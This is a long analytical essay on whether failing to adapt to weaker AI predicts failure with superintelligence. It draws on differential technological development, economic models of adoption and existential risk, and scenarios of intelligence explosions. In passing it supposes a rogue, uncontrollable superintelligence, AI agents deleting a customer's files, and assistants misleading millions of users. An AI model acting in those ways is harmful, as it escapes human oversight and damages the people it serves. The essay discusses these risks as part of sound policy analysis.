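# The order of AI risks: does failing to adapt to weaker AI predict failure with superintelligence?

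## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to worry about one of two periods. In the first, which has already begun, AI systems take over human work, help criminals and unsettle governments. The second would begin with superintelligence, AI that substantially outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task and that many researchers fear nobody could control. The economist Samuel Hammond linked the two periods in *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (April 2023), a four-paragraph piece published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. It ends by predicting that if the invention of superintelligence goes wrong, "it will probably be because we bungled the adaptation to sub-superintelligence".

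Hammond argues from economics that an AI better than every human expert would be enough to transform the economy, even if it were not superhuman, because its owners could copy it into billions of artificial workers. In the Solow model, a textbook model of economic growth, doubling both capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour doubles output. Human labour grows slowly, which limits growth. Copying AI workers would remove that limit and leave capital as the constraint, so Hammond expects 5,000 years of economic history to fit into a couple of months.

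Hammond argues that trouble starts even sooner for institutions, because AI need not surpass humans to begin "steamrolling" them. People will rely on those same institutions to manage later AI risks. Superintelligence would therefore arrive when governments were already struggling, and a failure to handle it would probably stem from that earlier struggle.

The easiest step to dispute is the claim that the safety of superintelligence relies on legislatures, courts and agencies. Someone who thinks safety depends only on whether the engineers at one company can make their system do what they intend could accept all of Hammond's economics and still reject his conclusion. Hammond considers that view too narrow. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays, he calls the neglect of AI's indirect effects on institutions "an enormous blind spot". *Liberalism Forever* (2026)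 makes a similar complaint about the literature on AI catastrophe, and argues that institutions can steer a society towards disaster or away from it. The purely technical view does seem hard to defend, since engineers work under laws and competitive pressures that their company can't change alone. But Hammond's four paragraphs contain no evidence on how much institutions matter.

### Superintelligence, weaker AI and adaptation

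The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans, which probably includes spam filters.

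Hammond's own usage has shifted too. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026), he reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, and judges that today's leading models "are already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition". Under that definition, the 2023 sentence would be about something that has already happened.

The stricter meaning, which Giella also reports, requires an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Such an intellect is still hypothetical. An example would be a single system that outdid the best chemists at designing drugs, the best diplomats at negotiating treaties, and the best experts at almost all other mental work.

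Weaker AI is any AI that does not beat the best humans at nearly everything, so it can still be very capable. Hammond describes current models that make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in an afternoon and for a few hundred dollars. Such models still count as weaker AI. The copied workers in the 2023 argument are harder to classify, because they are better than every human expert, which many people would already call superintelligence. If the economic upheaval needs systems that capable, it and superintelligence might arrive at about the same time, and society would have no earlier period in which to adapt or fail to adapt. The argument therefore depends on Hammond's remark that institutions come under strain before AI surpasses humans.

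Hammond did not define adaptation, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as adjusting society to reduce the expected harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and how they spread. One of the paper's examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people to get at a company's secrets. An AI model can automate the writing. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise the messages, and let very few of them open sensitive files. It can also plant misleading documents on its servers, so that stolen files are less useful to the thief. These measures all count as adaptation because they leave the AI model and access to it unchanged. Training the model to refuse such requests or restricting who may use it does not count.

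This narrows Hammond's sentence considerably. Letting a company release a reckless model is a mistake by the government, but it doesn't count as a failure to adapt. Continuing harm doesn't prove failure either. Bernardi and colleagues cite British roads as a case of successful adaptation because speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths, though cars there still kill pedestrians. A fair standard would depend on how much of the harm society could have prevented without giving up too much, and people will disagree about the answer. They may even disagree about whether failure means too much state control or too little. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) fear both a state that uses advanced AI to watch and control everyone and a state that loses its authority to private actors with their own AI. A government that avoids one of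 these outcomes could end up with the other.

### Four claims that get run together

"The order of AI risks matters" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the rest.

1. The ordering claim holds that the sequence in which AI capabilities arrive changes how well things go. Cases in which similar technologies arrived in different sequences, with different results, would support it. It would be false if the world ended up in the same place whichever capability came first, for instance because superintelligence swamped everything that had gone before.
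2. The forecasting claim holds that failing to adapt to weaker AI is evidence of later failure with superintelligence. This is a matter of track records. If governments that mishandle small hazards also tend to mishandle large ones, the claim gains support, whatever the reason for the pattern. If the two kinds of performance turn out to be unrelated, it loses most of its appeal.
3. The causal claim holds that failing to adapt to weaker AI makes later failure more likely. A correlation cannot establish this. Better evidence would be a mechanism that someone has traced from start to finish, or cases in which early failure came from bad luck, not bad government, and later performance suffered all the same. Evidence that early failures usually provoke repairs would count against the claim, and could even show that the effect runs the other way.
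4. The prerequisite claim holds that nobody can develop superintelligence safely unless society has adapted first. It is much the strongest of the four. One credible route to safe superintelligence through an unprepared society would refute it, and its defenders would have to close off every such route.

The easiest distinction to draw is between predicting a later failure and causing it. Suppose a government cannot hire people who understand software and needs three years to change a rule. It will cope badly with AI-written phishing now and with superintelligence later, and an observer of the first failure would be right to expect the second. But the same weakness caused both failures, and the phishing did not cause the later one. If a company eliminated phishing next year with a better mail filter, the government's record would improve, but its prospects with superintelligence would not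 change.

A weak capacity to adapt could cause both early and late failures. The framework of Bernardi and colleagues allows for this because it treats that capacity as distinct from any particular adaptation, and as something a society can build up. If weak capacity does cause both, the remedy is to strengthen it, since addressing each harm separately would leave the cause in place.

Conversely, early failures could contribute to later failure without predicting it. Countries that adopt AI fastest will probably meet its harms first and have the most early failures. They will also have the most people who understand the technology, so even if each failure leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, as a group they could still handle superintelligence no worse than other countries. A comparison of countries would then show no link between early failures and later ones, even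 though the early failures did damage.

Hammond does not make the prerequisite claim. The first part of *AI and Leviathan* says it is not "an argument for pausing AI development, even if we could", and suggests that defensive uses of AI may be the best hope for adapting. This fits better with the view that poor adaptation raises the danger than with the view that it rules out a safe result. The research organisation RAND has proposed an American strategy that also gives adaptation a more modest role. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, preparing society for disruption is one investment among many in the strategy, alongside safety research and emergency plans.

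Even if the prerequisite claim is true, it does not guarantee the forecasting claim, because societies can recover from early failures. Suppose that governments adapt badly to weaker AI in 2027 but repair the damage by 2032, and that superintelligence arrives in 2035. Society would then have adapted in time despite the early failure. How worrying today's failures are depends partly on how much time there is to fix them.

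### The direction of Hammond's sentence

Hammond's sentence is about what comes before a failure with superintelligence. Readers can easily misread it as the converse, that mishandling weaker AI will probably lead to mishandling superintelligence.

Write E for early failure, the bungled adaptation to weaker AI, and L for later failure with superintelligence. Hammond's sentence implies that P(E | L) is high, where P(E | L) is the probability that early failure came first, given that later failure happened. Anyone looking ahead from 2026 needs P(L | E) instead, the probability of later failure given early failure. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

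P(L | E) = P(E | L) × P(L) / P(E)

If later failure is much rarer than early failure, the probability of later failure given early failure, P(L | E), can be tiny even when the probability of early failure given later failure, P(E | L), is close to one. For example, nearly everyone who dies on Everest has climbed smaller mountains first, but very few people who climb smaller mountains die on Everest.

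The forecasting claim is only that early failure (E) makes later failure (L) more likely, not that later failure will happen. The claim is true exactly when P(E | L) is greater than P(E | not L), meaning that early failure is more common in histories that end badly than in those that end well. A high P(E | L) is therefore not enough. For example, if every society bungled its first encounter with every powerful technology, early failure would precede every success as well as every disaster, and a forecaster could learn nothing from it.

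Hammond's sentence isn't that empty, since the word "because" means that the early failure causes the later one, at least in most of the histories where superintelligence goes wrong. The sentence doesn't specify how common those histories are, so a reader could accept it and still put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. It also doesn't quite follow that early failures make later failure more likely in general. They might cause most of the disasters that happen but also prevent a larger number of others by frightening people into action, which would make later failure less likely on balance.

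### Order, speed and delay

Hammond's title is about order, but much of the alarm in the text is about speed. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, MichaelA (2021) distinguishes three reasons for wanting a technology to come more slowly. Ordering matters when some other development would make the technology less dangerous and so ought to come first. Gradualness matters when many small steps would be safer than a few big jumps. Distance from now matters when many kinds of protective work are going on anyway, and a later arrival would leave time for more of it.

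A commenter called tessa illustrated ordering with machines that print DNA. Biologists have been getting DNA from companies that voluntarily screen for would-be bioterrorists. A printer on the laboratory bench bypasses that screening, according to a *Science* article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Such machines have started to enter the market, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. The commenter would prefer cheap printers to come after decent screening. The date itself hardly matters, and delay helps only so far as it makes that order more likely. Printers in 2030 would be fine if good screening came in 2029, while printers in 2045 would be too early if it came in 2050.

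The same commenter tentatively suggested gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population, as an example for gradualness, because people would want a fair amount of time to watch how a release worked in practice. MichaelA notes that small steps also give people more chances to notice a danger and more time to work on it once they understand it clearly.

MichaelA's post is not quite consistent about where laws and norms belong. It first gives progress in AI policy and governance as an example of what might need to come before more capable AI, but later limits "ordering" to technologies and puts norms and governance under "distance from now". The broader usage is more helpful for AI, because so much adaptation consists of laws, training and habits.

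By these distinctions, Hammond's argument is only partly about order. He takes it as given that weaker AI will come before superintelligence, and he doesn't compare this sequence with any other. The order in which the weaker capabilities arrive could vary, and so could whether society adapts before superintelligence arrives. His worry about 5,000 years squeezed into a couple of months is about gradualness, because the same events in the same order, spread over a century, might leave governments time to keep up. *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which Hammond wrote later, raises a similar worry about problems that will be hard to adapt to in real time.

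In MichaelA's scheme, people who care about order should speed up the protective developments, while people who care about gradualness might try to slow progress after a sudden breakthrough, even if every protective tool they had planned for were already in place.

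## Why might the order in which technologies arrive matter?

The advice to put protection first is called differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom argued that a fully effective ban is close to impossible if a technology has large commercial potential and doesn't require rare materials or a large factory. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal with a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can, however, at least somewhat influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which one comes first. So Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

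His main example was advanced nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom, which someone might use to make tiny self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere. He wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build such weapons, because a secret shared by many people is extremely hard to keep. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before biological weapons.

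Technologies could often have arrived in a different order. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the massive pandemics in the Americas. That is probably too optimistic, since colonizers would have had to ship the vaccines across the Atlantic and be willing to give them to people whose land they were taking. But the order would still have mattered if vaccines had saved only some of those people.

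### Why superintelligence might come before other dangers

In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that having it early could help with nearly everything else. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology so much that defences would follow soon after the first dangerous replicators. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except possibly by making it easier to upload human minds into computers, which some people might prefer to AI as a route to superintelligence.

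A world that gets superintelligence before nanotechnology might therefore face one great danger, rather than the two it would face in the reverse order. This conflicts with the natural instinct to delay the most dangerous technology for as long as possible. The argument depends on superintelligence helping defenders at least as much as attackers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, calls that "not obvious at all" and points out that superintelligence makes the situation worse if attackers gain more.

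Bostrom developed the argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Preferred order of arrival". He added that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes by deploying countermeasures. The book also distinguishes state risks from step risks, which helps in thinking about delay. A state risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. Unless someone learns to deflect them, the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than by 2029. A step risk is danger that people meet once, in passing from one condition to another. The transition to superintelligence is a step risk, but it might also end several state risks.

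Every year of delay adds to a state risk, but delay affects a step risk only through how people use the time.

Natural hazards are a poor reason to hurry. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. At that rate, the risk over a century of waiting would be about 1 in 8,700, and almost any useful safety research done in that time would reduce risk by more than that. The case for hurrying therefore has to rest on dangers that people create, especially technologies that might otherwise arrive first.

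Bostrom was in no general hurry by 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the chapter, he judged the state risks of life before AI to be low next to the step risk of AI. He thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, partly because it would let people build machine intelligence with less understanding of how it worked. He also wanted some things to come before superintelligence. According to *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, cognitive enhancement (making people smarter) could help people solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. Brain emulation, the running of a copied human brain on a computer, might make the first transition to machine intelligence safer, but a second transition, to AI proper, could follow and bring its own step risk.

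The same summary includes Kenzi Amodei's objection that Bostrom may have underestimated the state risks. Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, so something probably stops nearly all of them from spreading. That obstacle is unlikely to be rogue superintelligence, which could spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is probably something that strikes before AI. But it could just as well lie in the past, at the origin of life billions of years ago.

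*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction to delaying superintelligence. One more year might well lower total risk, but hundreds or thousands of years probably would not, because alignment research would eventually bring diminishing returns while people invented other dangerous technologies. People alive today have another reason to want a shorter delay, since many of them will die waiting for medicine that advanced technology might bring. Bostrom returned to the question of timing in a 2026 paper.

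### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 20% step risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Technology A is another dangerous invention, such as nanotechnology. Introducing A carries a 10% step risk, and living with it afterwards carries a state risk of 0.2% a year until superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence goes well, it removes the danger of A completely.

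With superintelligence first, humanity survives with probability 80%. With A first and superintelligence 20 years later, humanity has to survive the arrival of A, then the 20 years, then superintelligence:

0.90 × 0.998²⁰ × 0.80 ≈ 0.69

So A-first loses by about 11 percentage points, unless having A makes superintelligence safer. Write s for the step risk of superintelligence in a world that already has A. Then A-first is the better order only if

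0.90 × 0.998²⁰ × (1 − s) > 0.80

which requires s to be below about 7.5%. In other words, A would have to remove more than 60% of the danger of superintelligence just to break even. That is a lot to ask of nanotechnology.

The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | A-first wins only if the step risk of superintelligence falls from 20% to below |
|---|---|
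| None | 7.5% |
| Superintelligence follows A after 5 years | 10.2% |
| Superintelligence follows A after 60 years | No reduction is enough |
| Superintelligence removes only half of A's step risk | 12.1% |
| A is harmless to introduce, and the 0.2% a year comes from other dangers | 16.7% |

The last row is the closest to adaptation. Teaching hospital staff to recognise AI-written phishing, or keeping offline backups of a power company's systems, carries negligible step risk. The main drawback of doing it first is the delay, and even a 20-year wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the step risk from 20% to 16%. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against waiting for another dangerous technology than against waiting for protection.

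Nobody knows the true value of any number in the example. The 20% is a matter of opinion. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk, but more polling wouldn't show how often such a catastrophe actually happens. The 10% for A isn't based on a track record either. People might learn something about the 0.2% from near misses, but only after A was in use. The 20-year gap is a forecast about two inventions that don't exist yet. The most important unknown is how much having A would change the danger of superintelligence. The example also assumes that superintelligence removes all the danger of A, which is easy to overlook because the arithmetic has no term for any danger that remains.

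### Learning about harm before wide adoption

The worked example treats each risk as fixed in advance. In practice, people learn how dangerous a technology is partly by using it, and the economists Acemoglu and Lensman modeled how fast to adopt a technology under those conditions. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology has disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

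Each year without a disaster is mildly good news. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming at all, as people see it, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were. Then Bayes' rule gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

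A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would switch a sector to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeded the expected loss. The expected loss is the probability of a disaster in the near future, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by the size of the damage. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage therefore switch first, and the others follow as confidence in the technology grows. When the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and half the sectors can't switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

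A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with capability, so a mistake with the technology does more harm. Most of the benefit also lies far in the future, so a short delay now hardly reduces it. In sectors where the damage is small compared with the benefits, the result reverses, and faster improvement is a reason for the technology to spread more quickly.

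Private firms would choose differently because they bear only part of the damage. They adopt too early and may also adopt in the wrong order. In the worst case, the sectors that endanger society most have the least to lose, so they adopt first when they should adopt last. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Keeping the technology out of the most harmful sectors until it looked reasonably safe would change the order, whereas a uniform tax on the technology would only delay everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of sector restrictions is always better than leaving firms alone.

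This supports the ordering claim well for ordinary AI products, but less well for superintelligence. The model requires the new technology to improve more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. Hammond's 5,000 years of economic history in a couple of months would be far too fast. Society in the model also survives the disaster and can respond to it, which might not be true with a superintelligence that nobody could switch off. The model also assumes that people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. If they learn mainly from use, they learn less by holding back, and the economists acknowledge that trying the technology in a few sectors could then make sense.

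Another economist, Joshua Gans, finds that in many scenarios, making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. That seems reasonable when the courts still function and the company can pay damages, but liability offers no protection against extinction, because no one would be alive to sue.

### Would faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a conclusion that sounds almost opposite to the case for gradual adoption: speeding up technology as a whole usually makes long-term survival more likely. They ask how likely humanity is ever to suffer an existential catastrophe. Their simplest model has only state risk. At each level of technology there is some hazard rate δ, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, and the probability of surviving indefinitely is

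S = exp(−∫ δ dt)

Cumulative risk is the area under the curve of risk over time. If all technology moves faster, the world passes through the same levels of risk but spends less time at each, so the area shrinks. If technology stops for good, the risk stays above zero forever and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If the world returned to 1924, life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

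The other part of the argument is about wealth. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and lose more by dying, so they are willing to pay more for safety. Risk could therefore rise for a while and then fall, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. The gains from speed can be modest. In the paper's worked example, a leap of ten years when the hazard is 0.1% a year raises the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%.

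Faster progress can raise step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Suppose policy does not respond and the hazard depends on the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. If ζ equals 1, each dangerous experiment carries the same risk however many others are going on, so faster progress makes the same experiments happen sooner without changing the total risk. If ζ is greater than 1, faster progress increases the total risk. Nobody has measured ζ for AI. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

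All of this concerns speeding up everything together, so it isn't really an argument against caring about order. The 2024 version includes an example of what can happen when technology speeds up but protections don't. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = 1/(1 + t)² at time t, shrinking as protective policies and tools improve on their own schedule. If A grows in line with (1 + t)^0.5, total risk is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If A grows in line with (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance is zero. The protections are the same in both cases, but technology outpaces them in the second, which is more or less Hammond's worry about institutions.

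Whether the real world resembles that example depends on how well policy keeps up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly assume that policy is optimal, though they acknowledge research arguing that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of their work, added that a country that fears conquest may pursue dangerous technology however rich it becomes. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the hope that greater wealth will lead to safety.

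In the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, another reader suggested that stagnation might be better if the coming peak of risk is very high. In these models, when the danger is a state risk, permanent stagnation can delay catastrophe for a long time but not prevent it. If the danger comes from the technological steps themselves, stopping completely is the safest course.

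How much risk is worth accepting for growth depends partly on values. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the acceptable level is determined by a parameter for risk aversion. If the parameter is above one, a planner accepts very little risk of extinction, however fast AI would make the economy grow. If it is one or lower, the planner accepts much more risk, and the faster the growth, the more risk the planner accepts.

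The value of a temporary pause depends on when it comes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures the value of a month's pause as the hazard that extra safety knowledge removes, minus the hazard that the pause itself adds. In one version of that model, a 12-month pause does the most good if it starts about nine months into a period of rapid AI progress, rather than immediately.

### Can anyone choose the order?

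Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, as Sandberg quotes it, holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, trying to steer technological development might seem pointless.

But technologies that all arrive eventually can still arrive in a different order. A ban on a weapon that fails after ten years won't keep the weapon from ever existing, but it is very useful if it delays the weapon until there is a vaccine. Nielsen makes a similar point about the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also mentions ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced computer chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and rivals might need well over a decade to catch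 up.

Sandberg examined a range of attempts to hold technologies back and found that none worked completely. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please its dairy industry. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Nuclear weapons have spread less than they might have because making them takes rare materials and demanding engineering. States banned blinding laser weapons before anyone used them in battle. Bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body makes the decisions. AI meets only some of these conditions. Training the strongest models takes enormous data centres, but demand is huge, many companies and states are competing, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy.

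Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones is, to my mind, a harder problem than controlling them.

 

*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), names three kinds of innovation worth advancing: safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less harmful; defensive technologies, which protect people against it; and substitutes, which replace it. This approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives, and they found that both are "sometimes viable". The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), reaches the same conclusion under a new name. Their leading example is low-emission energy, a very favourable case because the harm from fossil fuels was well understood and the substitutes were plainly cleaner.

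Nielsen gives examples of technologies that are hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Some people see brain-computer interfaces as a way for humans to keep up with AI, while others see them as a way for companies or governments to control what people think. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Bostrom listed superintelligence as a protective technology in 2002, but Nielsen suspects that few people would do so today.

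It gets harder to tell which technologies are protective the further ahead one looks. Nielsen readily classifies fire-resistant building materials and better aircraft engineering as protective, and much adaptation to existing AI is of this everyday kind. With technologies that are decades away, people could have the most influence when they know the least, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Radical Optionality* describes how governments face this problem with AI: they risk locking in bad rules if they act early, and may miss their chance if they act late. Nielsen advises continually re-examining which technologies count as protective and getting independent opinions from people who disagree. This would help, but a funder could still spend years advancing a technology and then discover that it was harmful rather than protective.

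Commercial incentives sometimes produce the right order without anyone planning it. Nielsen recounts that after three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on someone other than the customer. For example, refrigerator makers replaced toxic ammonia with CFCs, which were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer.

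Many of the harms people fear from AI fall on someone other than the customer. A company that buys an AI agent will notice if the agent deletes its files, but is much less likely to notice if thousands of such agents gradually make courts or elections harder to run. Even industry leaders seem to doubt that competition will set a safe pace. In a 2026 statement that Clark reproduces, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

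## Which AI capabilities and effects are arriving first?

Knowing which order would be safest helps little without some idea of which order is likely. Hammond's 2023 argument assumes that the economy goes through an upheaval before superintelligence arrives. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, treats the order as an open question. It sketches three paths and describes what the world would be like on each when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, and superintelligence could follow it within months or take much longer.

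### Three paths

In what Forethought calls the silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very rapidly. People then face superintelligence, possibly a rogue one, with much the same governments and companies they have today. Anyone who expects this should prepare to hand safety research over to AI systems, because humans would have too little time to do it themselves. Plans for a coordinated slowdown might also be worth trying. Most other problems could wait, since a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help with them, so nearly everything would depend on getting the first such systems right.

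In Forethought's second path, the turbocharged economy, the intelligence explosion starts only after AI has taken on increasingly large tasks in many industries, research has sped up in every field, some people have become trillionaires and many have lost their jobs. By then people have learned by trial and error how to handle AI agents, but governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may be in power. Useful preparation includes technical and legal rules for agents about as capable as humans, and measures that keep liberal governments relevant and prevent power from concentrating in a few hands.

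This is the path Hammond describes, though Forethought is less pessimistic about it. The upheaval could leave society richer, less corrupt and more willing to spend on safety. It could also lead to a growing unemployed class, small elites making decisions in secret, and wars over new technologies.

In the remaining path, "epistemics first", AI first changes how people learn about the world and make decisions. People routinely use it to find information, weigh options and reach agreements. When AGI arrives, anyone using the right systems understands the situation better than anybody can today, and very large groups may be able to coordinate. People who expect this path should start now on ambitious plans for coordination, and rely less on plans that assume groups will make decisions as they do today. They should also worry about assistants that mislead millions of users at once, and find ways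 to measure which tools are trustworthy.

### Changing the path or betting on one

Forethought suspects the order is "pretty malleable". It considers the silent path unusually dangerous, because people would face superintelligence without the help that earlier AI tools could have given. If that path is likely but not certain, funders could try to avoid it through differential technological development within AI, by speeding up uses that do little to bring superintelligence closer, such as tools that help rivals negotiate.

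Most AI products run on the same few models, so a ministry that buys a negotiating assistant is paying a company that may also be automating AI research. The assistant improves mainly when the underlying model does. Funders would probably do better to pay for work that AI companies neglect, such as independent tests of whether an assistant's advice is good.

Forethought also proposes improving the early changes themselves, whatever their order, which avoids the difficulty. Only people alive before the first big change can work on it, and they can predict it better than they can predict later ones. By the time of the later changes, more people will be paying attention to AI, and AI systems may be doing most of the planning. Forethought accepts that work on some later changes must start early.

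The main alternative is to plan only for the silent path. Someone might do this because AGI could arrive too quickly for other uses of AI to develop and spread. They might also think their effort would matter more on that path, because few others would be preparing, the stakes would be extreme, and planners could assume a world much like the present one.

Forethought finds neither reason very convincing. It argues that today's AI already seems close to what some big changes would require, that technologies rarely advance in large jumps, and that adoption can be sudden once a product is good enough. It agrees that neglect makes preparation more valuable, but it sees good opportunities on the other paths too, and doubts that people trying to help would be well placed to do so in a silent explosion. It suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than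 a world that AI has already transformed. Forethought may be right about this, but the reason people focus on the path has no bearing on how likely it is.

### Hammond's growth argument

Hammond's piece for the Foundation for American Innovation states the premise flatly: superintelligence "won't be developed until this economic phase transition is already well underway". The reasoning comes from the Solow model, which economists often write as

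Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income, roughly a third. Doubling labour alone multiplies output by only 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

Suppose a company copies AI workers until the workforce is a thousand times larger, while the amount of capital stays the same. Output rises a hundredfold, so output per worker falls to a tenth of what it was. If the copies are perfect substitutes for people, human wages also fall to a tenth. For output to grow as much as the workforce, the economy would need a thousand times as many machines and buildings, which is what Hammond means by "The limiter will be capital".

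The limit makes Hammond's timetable hard to believe. Fitting 5,000 years of progress into two months would require going 30,000 times faster than the historical average, although the economy hardly grew for most of those years. AI workers also need chips and power stations, which have to be built first. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), new chip factories take years to build. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took, but it is spread over eight years.

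Some economists object instead that work only humans can do will hold back everything else. *Interesting shallow round up*, a forum post, gives the example of research that consists of summarising papers and moving fluids between test tubes. If each step takes half the researcher's time and AI makes the summaries instant, research goes only twice as fast. Making the AI a million times better won't speed it up further until a robot can handle the test tubes.

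Hammond could still be right about the order of events if he is wrong about their speed, because the order requires only that upheaval come before superintelligence. But the limit on capital also casts doubt on the order. Transforming the economy takes enough chips to run billions of artificial workers, while a company automating AI research needs only enough for its own research and already owns many. AI research could therefore be automated well before the economy is transformed.

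### Could an intelligence explosion bypass the economy?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a software explosion, in which AI systems write better AI software, which produces better AI systems, all on existing chips. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. Other explosions also need AI to design better chips, which adds many months for manufacturing, or need robots to build the chip factories, which adds years. A software explosion could happen inside one company while the rest of the economy looked much the same, so it would be easier to miss than one that required robots to run mines and factories.

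Whether software alone is enough depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to the quality of its software, progress accelerates when doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles that quality. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of quality per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of quality takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress slows and the explosion dies out.

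Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 90% if robots build the factories too. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, but they still make Hammond's premise look much too confident, because a software explosion would probably come first if it came at all.

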